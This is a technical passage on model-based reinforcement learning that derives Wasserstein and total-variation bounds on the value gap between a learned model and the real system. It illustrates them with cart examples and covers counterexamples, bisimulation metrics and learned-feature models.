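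The hybrid could also take its last step in the real system, so K can be the constant of either kernel, whichever is smaller. This helps because an engineer can usually compute K for the model but not for the machine. Even simple models can have a K above 1. Asadi and colleagues describe a robot on a grid with obstacles, where K is 2 if distance is counted in cells. Two robots in neighbouring cells may both try to move up, and if a wall stops one, they end up two cells apart.

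### From state error to value

By the Lipschitz inequality for W1, the expected rewards on the real system and in the model after n steps differ by at most L_r·D_n. The gap in value is at most the discounted sum of these differences. In that sum, the term K^i appears at every step after the i-th, and the discounts of those steps add up to γ^(i+1)/(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ γL_rΔ/(1 − γ) × (1 + γK + (γK)² + …) = γL_rΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

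The series has a finite sum only if γK is below 1. K can therefore be slightly larger than 1, up to 1.11 for γ = 0.9 and 1.01 for γ = 0.99. The next section covers the case where γK is at least 1.

The bound in the simulation lemma contains the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. In the Wasserstein bound, 1/(1 − γK) replaces one of them, because earlier errors shrink or grow by a factor of K at each step. For γ = 0.99 and K = 0.5, this factor is about 2 instead of 100.

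The same bound follows from the steepness of the value function. Start the model's closed loop from two states a distance d apart. After n steps the two distributions are at most K^n·d apart, so their expected rewards differ by at most L_r·K^n·d. Adding these up with discounts shows that V̂^π has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_r / (1 − γK).

The one-step error m is therefore at most this constant times Δ. Substituting this into G ≤ γm/(1 − γ) gives the bound above. This derivation is often more useful in practice because anyone who has solved the model can measure the Lipschitz constant of V̂^π. If the measured constant is smaller than L_r/(1 − γK), the bound tightens in proportion.

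Asadi and colleagues prove the same limit for optimal values, with K now the largest Lipschitz constant of the kernel for any fixed action. Their proof uses value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values converge. If the current estimate has Lipschitz constant L, the next has at most L_r + γKL, and repeating this leads to L_r/(1 − γK). Taking the best action at each state doesn't increase the constant, because the maximum of several functions is no steeper than the steepest of them. Earlier proofs about efficient exploration in continuous spaces had assumed a Lipschitz value function. Asadi and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz model is enough, which may be easier to confirm.

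This derivation does not require bounded rewards, whereas the total variation bounds depend on the range of the rewards. However, the Wasserstein bound can grow without limit.

### A cart that stops slightly too far along

This example again uses the cart on its rail, with its position x measured from the mark in units of ten centimetres. The reward from the first section is then max(0, 1 − |x|). The policy now moves the cart half the remaining distance to the mark at each step, so the model is x′ = 0.5x. The real cart always stops one millimetre too far along, so it follows x′ = 0.5x + 0.01. The discount factor is 0.9.

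Here L_r = 1, K = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01, and the Wasserstein bound on the fixed-policy gap is

0.9 × 1 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.55) = 0.164.

The loss reaches this limit if the cart starts on the mark. In the model, the cart stays there and earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10. The real cart moves to 0.01, then 0.015, then 0.0175, and approaches 0.02. After t steps it is at 0.02(1 − 0.5^t), which is also the reward it loses at that step. The discounted total loss is 0.02 × (1/0.1 − 1/0.55) = 0.164. Asadi and colleagues show more generally that the bound is exact for deterministic linear systems with linear rewards.

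Total variation between the two next states is 1, so even the tight coupling bound is 9, the largest gap possible.

If the cart also slips at random, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in both the model and the real system, W1 is still 0.01 because one distribution is the other shifted by that amount. K is still 0.5. The Wasserstein bound is therefore the same for every σ, while total variation falls as σ grows.

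| Noise σ | One-step total variation | Total variation bound | Wasserstein bound | Actual gap from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.164 | 0.164 |
| 0.01 (1 mm) | 0.383 | 7.75 | 0.164 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 (1 cm) | 0.040 | 2.64 | 0.164 | 0.01 |
| 1 (10 cm) | 0.0040 | 0.35 | 0.164 | 0.0003 |
| 10 (1 m) | 0.00040 | 0.036 | 0.164 | below 0.000001 |

The two bounds cross at a σ of about 2.2, or 22 cm. With more noise, total variation gives the smaller bound. The cart then spends most of its time more than ten centimetres from the mark, where the reward is zero and an extra millimetre makes no difference. The Wasserstein bound still multiplies that millimetre by the full slope of the reward.

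Without noise, the Wasserstein bound grows in proportion to the offset and reaches 9 when the cart stops 5.5 cm too far along. For larger offsets, both bounds are vacuous. Since both bounds always hold, an engineer who can compute both may use the smaller one.

The last column shows that with noise, both bounds can be far above the actual gap. At the mark, a small shift in either direction now causes almost no loss of performance because the noise already scatters the cart to both sides, and neither formula includes this effect.

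### Keeping a learned model from stretching errors

K depends on the model as well as on the machine, so a designer can try to keep it small during training. Asadi and colleagues did this for neural networks in 2018. A network applies a series of simple operations, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of their constants. Three layers with constant 2, for example, give a network with a constant of at most 8. Adding a fixed number has constant 1, and so does the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, the constant of a matrix multiplication is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, so a designer can limit K by capping the size of the weights.

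They tested this on two standard control problems, Pendulum and Cart Pole, in which a cart balances a pole. For Cart Pole, they used 15,000 recorded transitions to train 20 network models at each value of k, a cap on the weights, and kept the model with the median validation error. They then trained a policy entirely inside that model and ran it on the actual task. For Pendulum, they used 10,000 transitions and a different policy-learning method. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on both problems.

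The bound suggests why. A loose cap allows a large K, which lets errors grow quickly along a simulated run. A tight cap prevents the network from fitting the real dynamics, which increases Δ. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues fitted five networks at once to points from five different curves, and the final Wasserstein error was lowest at intermediate caps. The experiments used small problems and did not compare the bound with the performance lost, so they support the theory's qualitative predictions more than its numerical values.

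Another of their experiments compared W1 with total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence as measures of model error. They generated 100,000 pairs of random ten-state systems and random models, with γ = 0.95, and checked how well each measure correlated with the error in value. When the reward of a state was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, W1 correlated better than the other two. It had no advantage when the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 10. W1 is informative only if states that are close under the chosen metric also have similar values.

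### When the policy's own steepness counts

Modern systems often train a policy entirely on simulated runs in which both the dynamics and the rewards come from learned models. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extend the bound of Asadi and colleagues to this case, for deterministic dynamics. They write the next state as f(s, a) and assume that f changes by at most L_f times the change in the state plus the change in the action. The reward has a constant L_r of the same kind, and the policy has a Lipschitz constant L_π. Two states a distance d apart then lead to actions at most L_π·d apart, and to next states at most L_f(1 + L_π)·d apart. This product takes the place of K:

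|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))).

Here ε_rew is the largest error in the learned reward, and γL_f(1 + L_π) must be below 1. The reward constant is also multiplied by 1 + L_π because the reward may depend on the action.

The formula separates the contribution of the policy from that of the dynamics, but it can give a much worse bound than using K directly. For the cart, suppose the dynamics are f(x, u) = x + u, where u is the push, and the policy is u = −0.5x. Then L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5, so L_f(1 + L_π) is 1.5 and the condition fails, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. But the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so K is only 0.5. The formula adds the effect of the push to that of the position, even though the push brings the cart back. It therefore gives a smaller constant for a policy that never pushes than for one that steers towards the mark. When feedback stabilises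 a system, K is worth computing for the whole closed loop.

Timor and colleagues tested their inequality on 525 combinations of system, policy and perturbed model, and it held for all of them. In the most extreme cases, the actual gap was above 99.8 per cent of the bound. At the median, however, the bound was about 29 times the actual gap for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and about 286 times the gap for a set of synthetic systems.

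A further test shows that much of the slack comes from the Lipschitz constants themselves. Timor and colleagues use the bound to divide a data budget between recorded transitions and reward labels. The best division depends on how strongly each kind of error affects the value. On 30 linear-quadratic problems, worst-case Lipschitz constants gave a ratio of transitions to labels that was too high by a median factor of about 2,000. In these problems γL_f(1 + L_π) was only about 0.23, so the error did not come from dividing by a number close to zero. On other problems, with value functions shaped like a sine or a hyperbolic tangent, they replaced the worst-case constants with the measured sensitivity of the value to each model error, and the median discrepancy was about 6 per cent. Measuring that sensitivity requires evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which they say may be impractical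 at scale.

For most learned models, the dynamics term is likely to matter more than the reward term. In an environment made of random neural networks, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much data reduced the reward model's error by about 89 per cent but the dynamics model's by only about 22 per cent. These were average squared errors on held-out data, which can be much smaller than the worst-case errors in the bound. It might help to have the model predict a compressed description of the state in which the Lipschitz constants are lower. The bound improves only if the lower constants reduce it by more than any increase in Δ raises it.

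### The best policy for the wrong model

The bounds so far concern the fixed-policy gap. For the loss of the model-optimal policy π̂, Zhou and colleagues apply the Lipschitz inequality to their bound from the first section, which uses the one-step error in V̂⋆:

V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × (Lipschitz constant of V̂⋆) × Δ,

where Δ is now the largest W1 error over all states and all actions.

The policy π̂ may be discontinuous. For example, if a robot is in a corridor with a charger at each end, and its reward falls as its distance to the nearest charger grows, the best policy sends it to the closer charger. The action therefore switches from full left to full right at the middle of the corridor. The value function has no jump there, because both directions are equally good at the midpoint.

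Zhou and colleagues compare averages of V̂⋆ under the two kernels only at the same state and action, so the policy's behaviour at neighbouring states does not matter in their proof. Timor and colleagues instead compare two trajectories that have already diverged, so they must bound how differently the policy acts on each. Their result holds for any Lipschitz policy, while that of Zhou and colleagues holds only for the policy that is optimal in the model. Zhou and colleagues still need the kernels to be weakly continuous, meaning that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state changes continuously with the current state and action.

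If the cart in the earlier example can make a push of any length, the model-optimal policy pushes it straight to the mark. In the model a push lands exactly where intended, but on the real machine it lands a millimetre too far along. The policy's value in the model is V̂⋆(x) = max(0, 1 − |x|) + 9, which has Lipschitz constant 1, so the loss is at most 18 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.18. The real cart lands at 0.01 every time. If it starts from the mark, its total loss compared with a policy that aims a millimetre short is 0.09, half the bound.

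Without the exact value function, one would have to use the general limit L_r/(1 − γK). For a fixed push, two carts stay the same distance apart, so K is 1 and the limit is 10. The bound on the loss would then be 1.8. The limit is ten times too large because it allows for any sequence of pushes, including those that leave the cart far from the mark.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a version that replaces the Lipschitz constant of V̂⋆ with the average of the Lipschitz constants of V⋆ and V̂⋆. This bound is tighter if the real system's value function is smoother than the model's. The version with V̂⋆ alone is more useful when the real value function is not Lipschitz but a smooth model approximates the system well.

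The same theorem covers errors in the noise. Suppose the designer knows how the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, but assumes the wrong distribution for the disturbance. If the next state moves by at most L_w times any change in the disturbance, then Δ is at most L_w times the W1 distance between the true and assumed disturbance distributions. For Gaussian disturbances with the same mean and standard deviations σ and σ̂, this distance is about 0.8 × |σ − σ̂|. A model that leaves out a small disturbance therefore has a small W1 error, at most about 0.8σ·L_w, although its total variation error can be 1.

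It also covers grids. To solve a continuous problem, a program often divides the state space into cells and treats all states in a cell as one. If no cell is wider than δ, the resulting errors in the reward and in the kernel are at most L_r·δ and K·δ. Zhou and colleagues recover an earlier result that the loss from this rounding is at most

2L_rδ / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γK)).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared because the grid model jumps at the edges of cells. Its value function is therefore not Lipschitz, and the proof has to use the real system's value function instead. For L_r = 1, γ = 0.9 and K = 0.5, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 10 requires cells no wider than 0.00275, or about a quarter of a millimetre on the cart's rail. The total variation error of such a grid can be 1 however small the cells are, so total variation gives no similar guarantee.

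### Long-run average reward

Some machines run for so long that the average reward per step matters more than a discounted sum. The discounted bounds go to infinity as γ approaches 1, but the discounted value does too. Under suitable conditions, the value multiplied by 1 − γ tends to the long-run average reward. Zhou and colleagues multiply the bound on the loss by the same factor, which cancels the 1/(1 − γ), and then let γ approach 1. The loss in average reward is therefore at most 2LΔ, where L bounds the Lipschitz constants of both optimal value functions for every γ close to 1. The argument would fail for a bound with 1/(1 − γ)², because one factor of 1/(1 − γ) would remain and grow without limit.

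Such an L exists if K is below 1 for both kernels at every fixed action. Then L = L_r/(1 − K), where K is the larger of the two constants. This condition is stronger than γK < 1, because without discounting, old errors fade only through the contraction of the system itself. Zhou and colleagues also require the state space to be compact, which for positions on a rail means that the rail has finite length and includes its ends.

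Another bound applies to systems whose next state is drawn from the same distribution with probability ε, regardless of the current state and action. An example is a machine that returns to its starting position with probability 0.05 at every step. One form of the bound multiplies the one-step error in the relative value function by 2/ε, which is 40 in this example. The relative value function measures the long-run advantage of starting in one state instead of another. A second form avoids this factor but also requires the relative value function of the model.

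If there are no actions to choose, applying the average-reward bound to every reward with Lipschitz constant 1 shows that the W1 distance between the two systems' long-run state distributions is at most Δ/(1 − K). The cart that covers half the remaining distance reaches this bound too. In the model it settles on the mark, and in reality it settles at 0.02, which is 0.01/(1 − 0.5).

Much of this theory predates the recent papers. Zhou and colleagues credit Gordienko and co-authors, who worked on the problem in the 1990s, with some of the first numerical bounds on the loss from a wrong model. They credit Hinderer (2005) with the Lipschitz constant of the optimal value. They also state that their discounted W1 bound recovers a corollary of Bozkurt and colleagues, whose version uses a weighted norm. The weights allow larger errors at states where the cost is larger, so this version also applies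 when the cost per step has no upper limit, as with a quadratic cost on an unbounded rail.

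## Where the Wasserstein bound fails, and what noise and the state metric change

The Wasserstein bounds in the previous section require nearby states to have similar next-state distributions. If the kernel jumps, a model can have an arbitrarily small W1 error and still predict a badly wrong value. Kara and Yüksel give a small example, stated in terms of cost, in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*.

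### A kernel that jumps

The state x is a number between −1 and 1, and it starts at 1. At each step the controller picks a number u in the same range and incurs a loss of (x − u)². Its choices don't affect the state. The controller is given the starting state, but its sensor returns only noise, so after the start its best choice is the expected value of x.

In the real system, a state at either end of the range moves to 1 or −1 with probability one half each, and every other state moves to 0. The model differs only at the two ends, where the state moves to 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n instead. Its W1 error is therefore 1/n at the ends and zero everywhere else.

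The real state stays at the ends forever. The best choice after the first step is 0, which costs 1 each time, so the total is γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ). In the model, the state leaves the ends on the first move and goes to 0 on the second, so the only cost is γ(1 − 1/n)², which tends to γ as n grows. With γ = 0.9, the real cost is 9, but the model's cost tends to 0.9 even as the model becomes more accurate.

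The Wasserstein bound fails because the real system's kernel jumps at state 1. The states 1 and 1 − 1/n are 1/n apart, but their next-state distributions on the real system are 1 apart in W1. K would have to be at least n for every n, so no finite K exists. Total variation between the two kernels is one, and the bound based on it holds but is vacuous.

The error can also have the opposite sign. In a second version, the controller sees the state and must pick either −1 or 1. On the real system it can always match the state, so its cost is zero. In the model the state soon reaches 0, where either choice has a cost of 1, and the total cost tends to γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 for γ = 0.9.

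Robots meet such jumps when they touch things. Suppose a walking robot puts its foot on the edge of a step. If the foot lands 1 mm further back, it misses the edge and drops 200 mm. Two states 1 mm apart then lead to states 200 mm apart, so K is at least 200, and γK is far above 1 for any usual discount factor. Grasping is similar, since a gripper that closes 1 mm short of a handle fails to grasp it. A rounded edge or a soft foot makes K finite, but K can still be far too large for the bound to apply.

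### A policy that fails where the model never went

In the first example, the model's optimal policy is also optimal on the real system, because picking 0 is best on both. Kara and Yüksel construct another example in which the policy's loss is large. The state lies between 0 and 2, and there are three actions. The cost of actions 0 and 1 is the amount by which the state exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't, and the cost of action 2 is always 3. On the real system, every action moves the state to 1. In the model, repeating action 1 from state 0 moves the state to 1 − 1/n and keeps it there forever, at no cost.

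The model never reaches state 1 from that start, so a policy can take action 2 there and still be optimal in the model. The real state moves to 1 immediately, and the policy then incurs a cost of 3 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 27, while the best policy has zero cost. (Kara and Yüksel give 3/(1 − γ), or 30, which also counts the first step.) The W1 error is at most 1/n, and the real kernel is as smooth as possible, since its K is zero.

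The problem disappears if the policy is optimal in the model from every starting state, as Zhou and colleagues assume for their bound in the previous section, because such a policy never takes action 2. A policy trained in a simulator from a single starting position might take it, because training doesn't optimize the policy's actions in states that the simulated runs miss.

### Which kinds of convergence are enough

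Kara and Yüksel also prove positive results about sequences of models that approach the true kernel, and they compare three kinds of convergence. Weak convergence means that the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges, and W1 convergence implies it. Setwise convergence extends this to bounded functions with jumps, and therefore to the probability of each event. Convergence in total variation also requires the probabilities of all events to converge at a common rate. The table gives their results for a controller that sees the state.

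| Convergence of the model | Kernel must be continuous in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (implied by W1) | State and action | Optimal values converge. The loss tends to zero if the policy is optimal in the model from every state. |
| Setwise | Action | As for weak convergence |
| Total variation | Action | Optimal values converge, and the loss tends to zero for any model-optimal policy. |
| Total variation, uniform over states and actions | Nothing | Numerical bounds on the gap and the loss |

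The last row needs only a bounded cost. The other rows also need a continuous cost, a compact set of actions, and convergence that still holds when the inputs change slightly. For weak convergence, this means that if states and actions approach a limit as the model improves, the model's next-state distributions must approach the true distribution at that limit. The jump example violates this condition because the model sends 1 − 1/n to 0 for every n, but the real system sends 1 to the ends.

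Another example shows that pointwise convergence is not enough, even in total variation. The action u is a number between 0 and 1, and the model moves the state to a point drawn uniformly between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. For any fixed u below 1, uⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the model approaches the real system, where the point is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But for every n the controller can pick a u so close to 1 that uⁿ is still 0.37, which places the state where the cost is lowest. The average cost per step is then 1.1 in every model, while no action achieves less than 1.42 on the real system. The largest total variation distance over all actions is 1 for every n, so the uniform bound is vacuous and the example does not contradict it.

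Noisy sensors can make robustness easier to prove. If the distribution of sensor readings changes continuously with the state, in total variation, then weak convergence with a continuous kernel is enough to guarantee robustness for any model-optimal policy. With such a sensor, the readings at 1 and at 1 − 1/n would be almost the same, so the policy that took the high-cost action at exactly 1 would have incurred that cost in the model too.

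### Unstable closed loops

The discounted Wasserstein bound also requires γK < 1. Suppose the cart's rail slopes down on both sides of the mark and the policy pushes too weakly to hold the cart, so its distance from the mark grows by 20% at each step. Then K = 1.2, and with γ = 0.9, γK is 1.08, so the bound does not exist.

The gap itself can be infinite if rewards have no lower limit. As before, suppose the real cart stops one millimetre too far along, which is 0.01 in units of ten centimetres. If both runs start on the mark, the model's cart stays there, while the real cart is 0.05 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) away after n steps. If the reward kept falling with distance, the discounted sum of these errors would grow without limit.

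The cart's actual reward never drops below zero, so the cart can lose at most 1 per step. Capping each step's error at 1 gives a finite bound of 2.94 out of a possible 9, and the cart that starts on the mark loses exactly this much. A better simulator helps less than it would in a stable loop. Reducing the simulator's error tenfold, to a tenth of a millimetre, lowers the gap only to 0.94, because the cart still rolls away, just a few steps later than before.

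Total variation bounds do not involve K. Without noise, the coupling bound is 9 and therefore vacuous. If both carts slip at random with a standard deviation of one centimetre, the bound is 2.64, the same as for the stable cart in the previous section.

The bound remains useful for short tasks. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) assumes that K is below 1/γ for its learned models, but calls this assumption relatively strong and notes that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time. For the unstable cart with a one-millimetre error, the uncapped bound is 0.40 over ten steps and 28 over fifty, which is more than the largest possible gap.

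### Rewards and safety events with a sharp edge

A small W1 error does not limit the change in the probability of an event. If the model puts the cart exactly at the end of the rail and the real cart goes a micrometre further, the probability of falling off changes from 0 to 1. A small W1 error also does not limit the change in expected reward when the reward drops suddenly at an edge, because such a reward has an infinite Lipschitz constant.

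W1 does give a limit if the event has a safety margin. Let A be a set of bad states, and let A_r be the same set widened by a distance r, so that it contains every state within r of A. If the W1 distance between the true distribution and the model's is at most δ, then

P(A) ≤ P̂(A_r) + δ/r.

To prove this, take the coupling of a real outcome X and a modelled outcome Y with the smallest average distance, which is at most δ. Whenever X is in A, either Y is in A_r or the two outcomes are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, they are more than r apart with probability at most δ/r. Adding this to the probability that Y is in A_r gives the result.

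For example, suppose the cart's stopping position under the model is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the rail ends five centimetres beyond the mean. Under the model, the cart falls off with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. With a W1 error of a tenth of a millimetre, the limit depends on the margin as follows.

| Margin r | Model's probability of the widened set | δ/r | Limit on the true probability |
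|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 0.000003 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 1 cm | 0.00003 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 cm | 0.0013 | 0.005 | 0.0063 |
| 3 cm | 0.023 | 0.0033 | 0.026 |

An engineer may use the margin that gives the smallest limit, and that margin is close to 2 cm here. Like the total variation guarantee, this one is weak for rare failures. To certify a failure probability of one in a million with a one-centimetre margin, the W1 error would have to be below ten nanometres.

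The term δ/r is large because W1 averages the error over all outcomes. Moving a few outcomes in a thousand by several centimetres can give the same W1 error as moving every outcome by a tenth of a millimetre. If the engineer knows that the simulator is never wrong by more than a tenth of a millimetre, the term disappears, and widening the set by that amount is enough.

Adding up the errors at each step extends the argument to whole runs. With K = 0.5, the expected distance between the real and modelled carts is at most 2Δ, where Δ is the one-step error. The probability that they are more than r apart at some point in 50 steps is therefore at most 100Δ/r. If Δ = 0.01 mm and the margin r is 2 cm, the bound is the model's probability of reaching the widened set plus 0.05.

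### Converting one distance into the other

On a finite set of states, W1 is at least total variation (TV) times the smallest distance between two distinct states, and at most TV times the largest distance, the diameter. The lower bound holds because every coupling moves at least a fraction TV of the probability, and moves it at least the smallest distance. The upper bound holds because some coupling moves only that fraction, and moves it no farther than the diameter. The upper bound also holds on a continuous state space of finite diameter.

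*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2025) uses the lower limit to transfer a result from total variation to Wasserstein distance. The method requires the influence of the starting state to fade under every kernel in the ambiguity set, so the paper first calculates how large the set can be in total variation while meeting this condition. Multiplying that radius by the smallest spacing between states gives a safe Wasserstein radius. A total variation radius of 0.02 becomes a Wasserstein radius of 0.02 cm on a grid with one-centimetre spacing, 0.002 cm on a one-millimetre grid, and zero on a continuous rail.

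Gaussian noise makes a similar conversion possible on a continuous state space. Suppose the next state is a position, random or not, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that the model has the same noise but a different position. If W1 is the distance between the two positions before the noise, then

TV ≤ W1 / (σ√(2π)).

For two fixed positions, the inequality follows from the Gaussian overlap formula in the second section, because total variation rises most steeply at zero shift, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)). For random positions, we couple them so that their average distance is W1, apply the inequality to each pair, and average the results. The quantity σ√(2π), about 2.5σ, replaces the smallest spacing between states.

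### Why noise makes total variation usable

With this conversion, a small physical error gives a small total variation bound, even if the policy or the value function is discontinuous. For γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 9, and the coupling bound limits it to 1 if the model's mean is off by at most 3 per cent of σ.

Noise smooths the value function before the bound uses it. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives a function of the intended position whose Lipschitz constant is at most the original function's range divided by σ√(2π). If the landing position of the walking robot's foot has a standard deviation of one centimetre, moving the target by a millimetre changes the probability of missing the step by at most 0.04. Without noise, the same move could change that probability from 0 to 1.

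Gaussian noise would also make the two costs converge in Kara and Yüksel's first example, if the state could leave the range from −1 to 1. After the first move, neither the real nor the modelled state would ever be exactly at an end of that range again, so both would move close to 0. The kernel would still jump and K would still be infinite, but the total variation between the kernels would be at most 0.4/(nσ), which tends to zero as n grows.

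Kara and Yüksel give a more general condition. When the noise has a continuous density and the next state is a smooth, invertible function of the noise, models converge in total variation at each state and action if their inverse functions converge.

Errors in the noise itself are simpler. If the next state is a known function f(x, u) plus a disturbance with the wrong distribution, the distance between the kernels at every state and action equals the distance between the two disturbance distributions, in both W1 and total variation. This holds even if f is discontinuous. For Gaussian disturbances with mean zero, overestimating the standard deviation by 10 per cent gives a total variation distance of 0.046. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (2020) makes the same point for long-run average cost, where the kernels converge in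 the same sense as the disturbance distributions.

Three conditions limit this use of noise. The real system has to be noisy, because if it is deterministic, adding noise to the model alone leaves total variation at one. The noise must also reach every state variable in which the model is wrong. If it affects only the cart's velocity and the model misplaces the cart's next position, the supports can still be disjoint. The noise also has to be large compared with the model error, and systems with that much noise often perform worse.

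### Choosing the state metric

W1, K and the Lipschitz constant of the reward all depend on the state metric. Converting every distance from centimetres to metres does not change a bound, because W1 becomes a hundred times smaller and the reward's Lipschitz constant a hundred times larger. But the relative weights the metric gives to different state variables can determine whether a bound exists.

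Suppose that in one step a closed loop turns position x (in cm) and velocity v (in cm/s) into 0.5x + 2v and 0.5v. The loop is stable, since the velocity halves at each step and the position then settles. If the metric adds the differences in position and velocity with equal weight, two carts that start at the same position with velocities 1 cm/s apart end up 2 cm apart with a velocity difference of 0.5 cm/s. K is therefore 2.5, and no discounted bound exists for γ = 0.9. If the metric gives velocity ten times the weight of position, the initial difference is 10 and the next one is 2 + 5 = 7, so K is 0.7. But velocity errors in the model then also count ten times as much. With errors of 0.1 cm in position and 0.01 cm/s in velocity, Δ is 0.2, and the bound on the gap is 0.49.

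A metric can also be capped where extra distance no longer matters. If every distance above ten centimetres counts as ten, the W1 error of the faulty brake in the first section falls from 3.9 to 2 cm, and the bound on the drop in expected reward falls from 0.39 to 0.2. The slick rail's W1 stays at 0.3 cm. With such a cap, the bound is never larger than the ordinary Wasserstein bound or the total variation bound.

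When the state is an image, the pixel-by-pixel difference is often a poor metric. Gelada and colleagues note that an Atari frame has 33,600 pixel values, although the positions and velocities of three objects are enough to play Pong. Suppose two frames differ only in the position of a small ball on a plain background. If the ball's two images don't overlap, the pixel-by-pixel difference is the same however far apart they are. Wasserstein distance on raw pixels then has much the same weakness as total variation.

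### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave, regardless of their physical distance. It extends an older notion, bisimulation, under which two states are equivalent if every action gives them the same reward and the same probability of moving to each class of equivalent states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object that this requires exact agreement, so a tiny change in an estimated probability can separate two equivalent states. Their metric changes gradually instead. In the form that *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives, it is the solution d of

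d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) },

where P(s, a) is the next-state distribution and W_d is the Wasserstein distance with d itself as the state metric.

The definition is circular, but repeated substitution solves it, starting from d = 0 for every pair. The first round gives the difference in immediate reward, the second adds the differences one step later, and so on. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the process converges to a single solution.

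The optimal value function has Lipschitz constant 1 under this metric. Value iteration and the iteration that defines the metric both start from zero. If the current value estimates of any two states differ by at most the current distance between them, then after one more round they differ by at most the maximum, over actions, of the difference in reward plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions. This maximum is the updated distance, so the bound holds at every round and in the limit.

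With d computed from the model, the bound of Zhou and colleagues becomes

V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × Δ_d,

where Δ_d is the largest W_d distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions. No condition on K remains. A jump in the kernel or an unstable loop simply places the affected states far apart. If an ordinary metric satisfies γK < 1 for every fixed action, d is at most L_r/(1 − γK) times that metric, so the new bound is at least as tight as the old one.

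The maximum over actions can make d very pessimistic. If the cart can make a push of any length, two nearby positions on the slope of the reward are ten times as far apart in d as on the rail, because the same sequence of pushes can keep the cart on the slope forever from either position. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a version for a single policy, which replaces the maximum with that policy's own rewards and transitions. For the policy that pushes straight to the mark, this reduces the factor from ten to at most one.

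The model error in Kara and Yüksel's first example is also large under the single-policy metric. For a controller that always picks 0, the distance in the model between 1 and 1 − 1/n tends to 0.9, since one state incurs a cost of about 1 at the next step and the other does not. The model error is therefore about 0.9 instead of 1/n. Multiplying this by γ/(1 − γ) gives 8.1, the actual gap in the limit.

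Ferns and colleagues compared their metric with one based on total variation, which starts by assigning a distance of 1 to every pair of states that are not exactly equivalent. They used both metrics to merge similar cells of a five-by-five grid. The results were close for γ = 0.1. For large γ, as the tolerance increased, the total variation version went abruptly from merging nothing to merging the whole grid into one state, but it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

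Computation time is the main obstacle to using exact bisimulation metrics. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a worst-case running time proportional to |S|³ log |S| for each Wasserstein distance, where |S| is the number of states. With a thousand states, each distance takes several billion operations, and every round requires one distance for each action and each of half a million state pairs. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (2022) concludes that large or continuous problems need fast approximations. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) constructs a worst-case control problem whose value equals the bisimulation metric between two chosen states. The formula for d already resembles such a problem because it has a maximum over actions and, inside W_d, a minimum over couplings.

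### Learned features

DeepMDP avoids computing distances between all pairs of states. A neural network maps each observation to a short list of numbers, its features, and a second model predicts the reward and the next features. Training reduces the reward error ε_rew and the Wasserstein error Δ between the predicted and actual features. If the model's value function has Lipschitz constant L in the features, Gelada and colleagues show that the values of a policy in the model and in the environment differ by at most

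(ε_rew + γLΔ) / (1 − γ),

where both errors are the largest over all states and actions. They also prove that if both errors are zero, two states with different values never receive the same features, for any policy whose value is Lipschitz in the model.

A small Δ does not guarantee a small bound. If the network divides all its features by 100, Δ becomes 100 times smaller and the Lipschitz constant L becomes 100 times larger, so the bound stays the same. Training therefore has to control L as well.

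Gelada and colleagues link their Wasserstein-based models to bisimulation. They extend the guarantees about the model, but not those about the features, to other distances, including total variation. In a synthetic environment, their trained network recovered the simple structure behind high-dimensional observations. On Atari games, adding the two training errors as an extra objective considerably improved a standard model-free method.

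Delgrange and colleagues adapt the framework to discrete features and to safety. With the discrete metric on the features, the best Lipschitz constants of the small model are computable in polynomial time. To handle events with a sharp boundary, they require the features to preserve labels such as "failed", so that a safe state and a failed one never have the same features. The corresponding bisimulation metric puts any two states with different labels one unit apart. This makes the discounted probability of failure Lipschitz, but any probability that moves across the boundary, even by a micrometre, then adds its full amount to the Wasserstein distance.

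### The error in the value function alone

The one-step error m from the first section, also called the value-specific discrepancy, gives a still tighter bound. Whatever the state metric, m never exceeds its W1 or total variation bound, and it can be much smaller because errors in different directions may cancel.

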